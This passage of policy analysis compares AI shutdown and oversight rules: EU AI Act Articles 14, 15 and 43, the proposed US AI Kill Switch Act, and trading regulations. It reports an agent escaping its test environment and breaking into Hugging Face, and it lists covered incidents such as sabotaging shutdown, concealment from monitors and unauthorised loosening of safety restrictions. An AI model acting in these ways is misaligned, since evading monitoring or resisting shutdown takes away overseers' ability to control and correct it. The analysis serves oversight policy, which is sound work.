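Article 14 requires providers to supply high-risk systems in such a way that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. The safe-state condition matters because stopping is not always safe, as Waymo's halted taxis showed. But the article sets no time limit, and it requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Overseers must also be able to override or reverse an output, but reversing one, such as the rejection of a job applicant, does not change the system that produced it.

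Under Article 15, providers of systems that continue to learn after they go into service must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops. The shop's agent has a loop of this kind between its refunds and its ratings. The article also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to make a system robust. An earlier version could serve as a backup, but the article does not require one.

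Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. A learning system can change without a new assessment if the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's plan but is binding law. It also involves less outside scrutiny, because for most of the uses on the high-risk list the provider does the assessment itself.

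None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start to apply in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

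### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, H.R. 9917, would require the largest AI developers to be able to shut their systems down. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would review these definitions every year.

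A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from running, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring a graduated set of measures: slowing the system, disabling one capability, suspending the whole system, shutting it down, or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The last measure is the clearest reference to rollback in any of these texts, but the department would not have to require it. Moving to an earlier model could cause problems for customers, whose prompts and memories would still be written for the newer one.

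The company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which the bill defines as any of four things:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

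Loss of control can include altering safety restrictions without authorisation, so the bill covers some self-modification. It is less clear how the bill would apply if an operator had authorised nightly edits in general and one of them loosened a restriction.

If the department determined that an incident had occurred, it could consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence and then order the company to act. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Penalties would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order.

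The bill had not become law by late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. PolicyRisk lists no roll-call votes on the bill, but does list cosponsors from both parties who had joined by 5 October. Lieu wants the House to pass it before the current Congress ends in early January.

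### Would it have helped?

The sponsors of the kill switch bill argue that no law currently requires the companies it covers to keep a working way to stop their systems. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported such a requirement. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a supporter, argues that just as good brakes let cars go faster, being able to stop their agents will help companies win customers for riskier work.

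Lieu's office also says the bill addresses the problems caused by two recent incidents, though this is doubtful in both cases. In one, an agent built on OpenAI's models left its test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The other was the June order that barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models.

The OpenAI incident began during an internal evaluation and involved an unreleased model, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill counts only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and involve systems that a company offers to others. The testing exclusion is reasonable because developers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown in order to study them, and having to report every such test to the government would discourage the research. A lawyer could argue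 that the test ended when the agent left it, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and it might not cover a model used only inside the company. An agent's escape from a test could therefore go unreported even if it damaged somebody else.

The Anthropic models were on sale, but the government acted because researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards. Such a discovery alone is not one of the four kinds of covered incident, so the emergency power might not have been available. The requirement that operators be able to suspend particular accounts or patterns of use could have helped more, because it would have given the government and the company a narrower measure to agree on than a ban by nationality.

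In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, doubts that the government could use such a law quickly enough against a cyber intrusion. The bill's timetable supports his doubt, because the department might learn of an incident 15 days after the company does and would then have to consult two other parts of the government. An agent sending 40 wrong messages a minute would send 864,000 in 15 days. The objection applies much less to the duty on companies, because they could use their own switch without waiting for an order.

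Thierer also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to do better. The lower the minimum, the more serious this problem is. The bill does not set a maximum time for a shutdown or require drills or a second route to the controls. The department could add these requirements in its rules, but on how to shut a system down, the bill calls only for voluntary standards from the department. If the rules are loosely written, a company could comply with a switch it had tried once. Thierer prefers to leave safety to competition. A stricter minimum would also address his concern, though he would probably object to the cost, since he fears that American developers will fall behind Chinese ones.

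His concern about abuse is harder to answer with better drafting. A government could use the power to shut down a widely used source of information to suppress content it dislikes. Judicial review and a report to Congress would provide some protection, but only after the shutdown had begun.

### A switch that exists but cannot be reached

The texts give different answers to the four questions:

| Text | Who must be able to stop the system | How fast | Going back to an earlier version | Changes the system makes to itself |
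|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU trading regulation | The firm | Immediately | Not required | A person reviews each material change first |
| US market access rule | The broker, through automatic blocks | Before a bad order reaches the exchange | Not required | No review, but the same limits apply |
| FDA guidance on change plans | Not part of the plan | Not part of the plan | Version control, but no way back among the plan's parts | Permitted within the approved plan |
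| EU AI Act, from 2027 | The people overseeing the system | No time given | Single outputs only | Permitted if documented in advance |
| AI Kill Switch Act, if passed | The company, on its own decision or the government's order | "As soon as practicable" after an order | The department must consider it | Unauthorised changes to safety restrictions may count as an incident |

An operator can have a switch and be unable to reach it, as happened to Facebook's engineers in 2021. The EU trading regulation comes closest to making that illegal. It requires firms to be able to cancel orders immediately, which a firm locked out of its switch cannot do. Compliance staff must be able to use the switch themselves or be in contact at all times with someone who can. The firm must test how its staff would reach each other in an emergency, including at night, and must plan for the loss of systems, staff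 and offices. ESMA adds that a firm using a supplier's algorithm should be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent or help. The regulation does not explicitly require a separate network for the controls, so a firm could pass its communication tests and still be unable to use the switch when its network fails.

The SEC's staff expect brokers to be able to adjust their controls in real time, and a broker locked out of its controls would also have trouble showing that it could. But the lockout would do less harm, because the blocks keep rejecting bad orders even when nobody can log in.

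Article 14 of the AI Act is harder to apply. A system designed with a stop button that its overseers cannot reach would fail the requirement, because they could not use it to interrupt the system. But if the provider supplies a working button and its login breaks at the customer's office a year later, the provider may have met its duty. The customer's duty is mainly to assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The article does not require either of them to test the button regularly.

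The FDA's change plans could be in perfect order with no reachable switch at all, since they concern something else.

The AI Kill Switch Act would be the easiest stop provision to satisfy with a switch that staff cannot reach. It requires a company to "maintain a technical capability", and a company whose staff were locked out could argue that it still had one. If that argument failed, the company could call the lockout a technical defect, which is not a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. After an emergency order, a company that needed seven hours to get into its own building could argue that it had acted as soon as practicable. The department could close much of this gap in its rules by setting a maximum time from decision to shutdown and requiring companies to show they can meet it with their usual login and network switched off.
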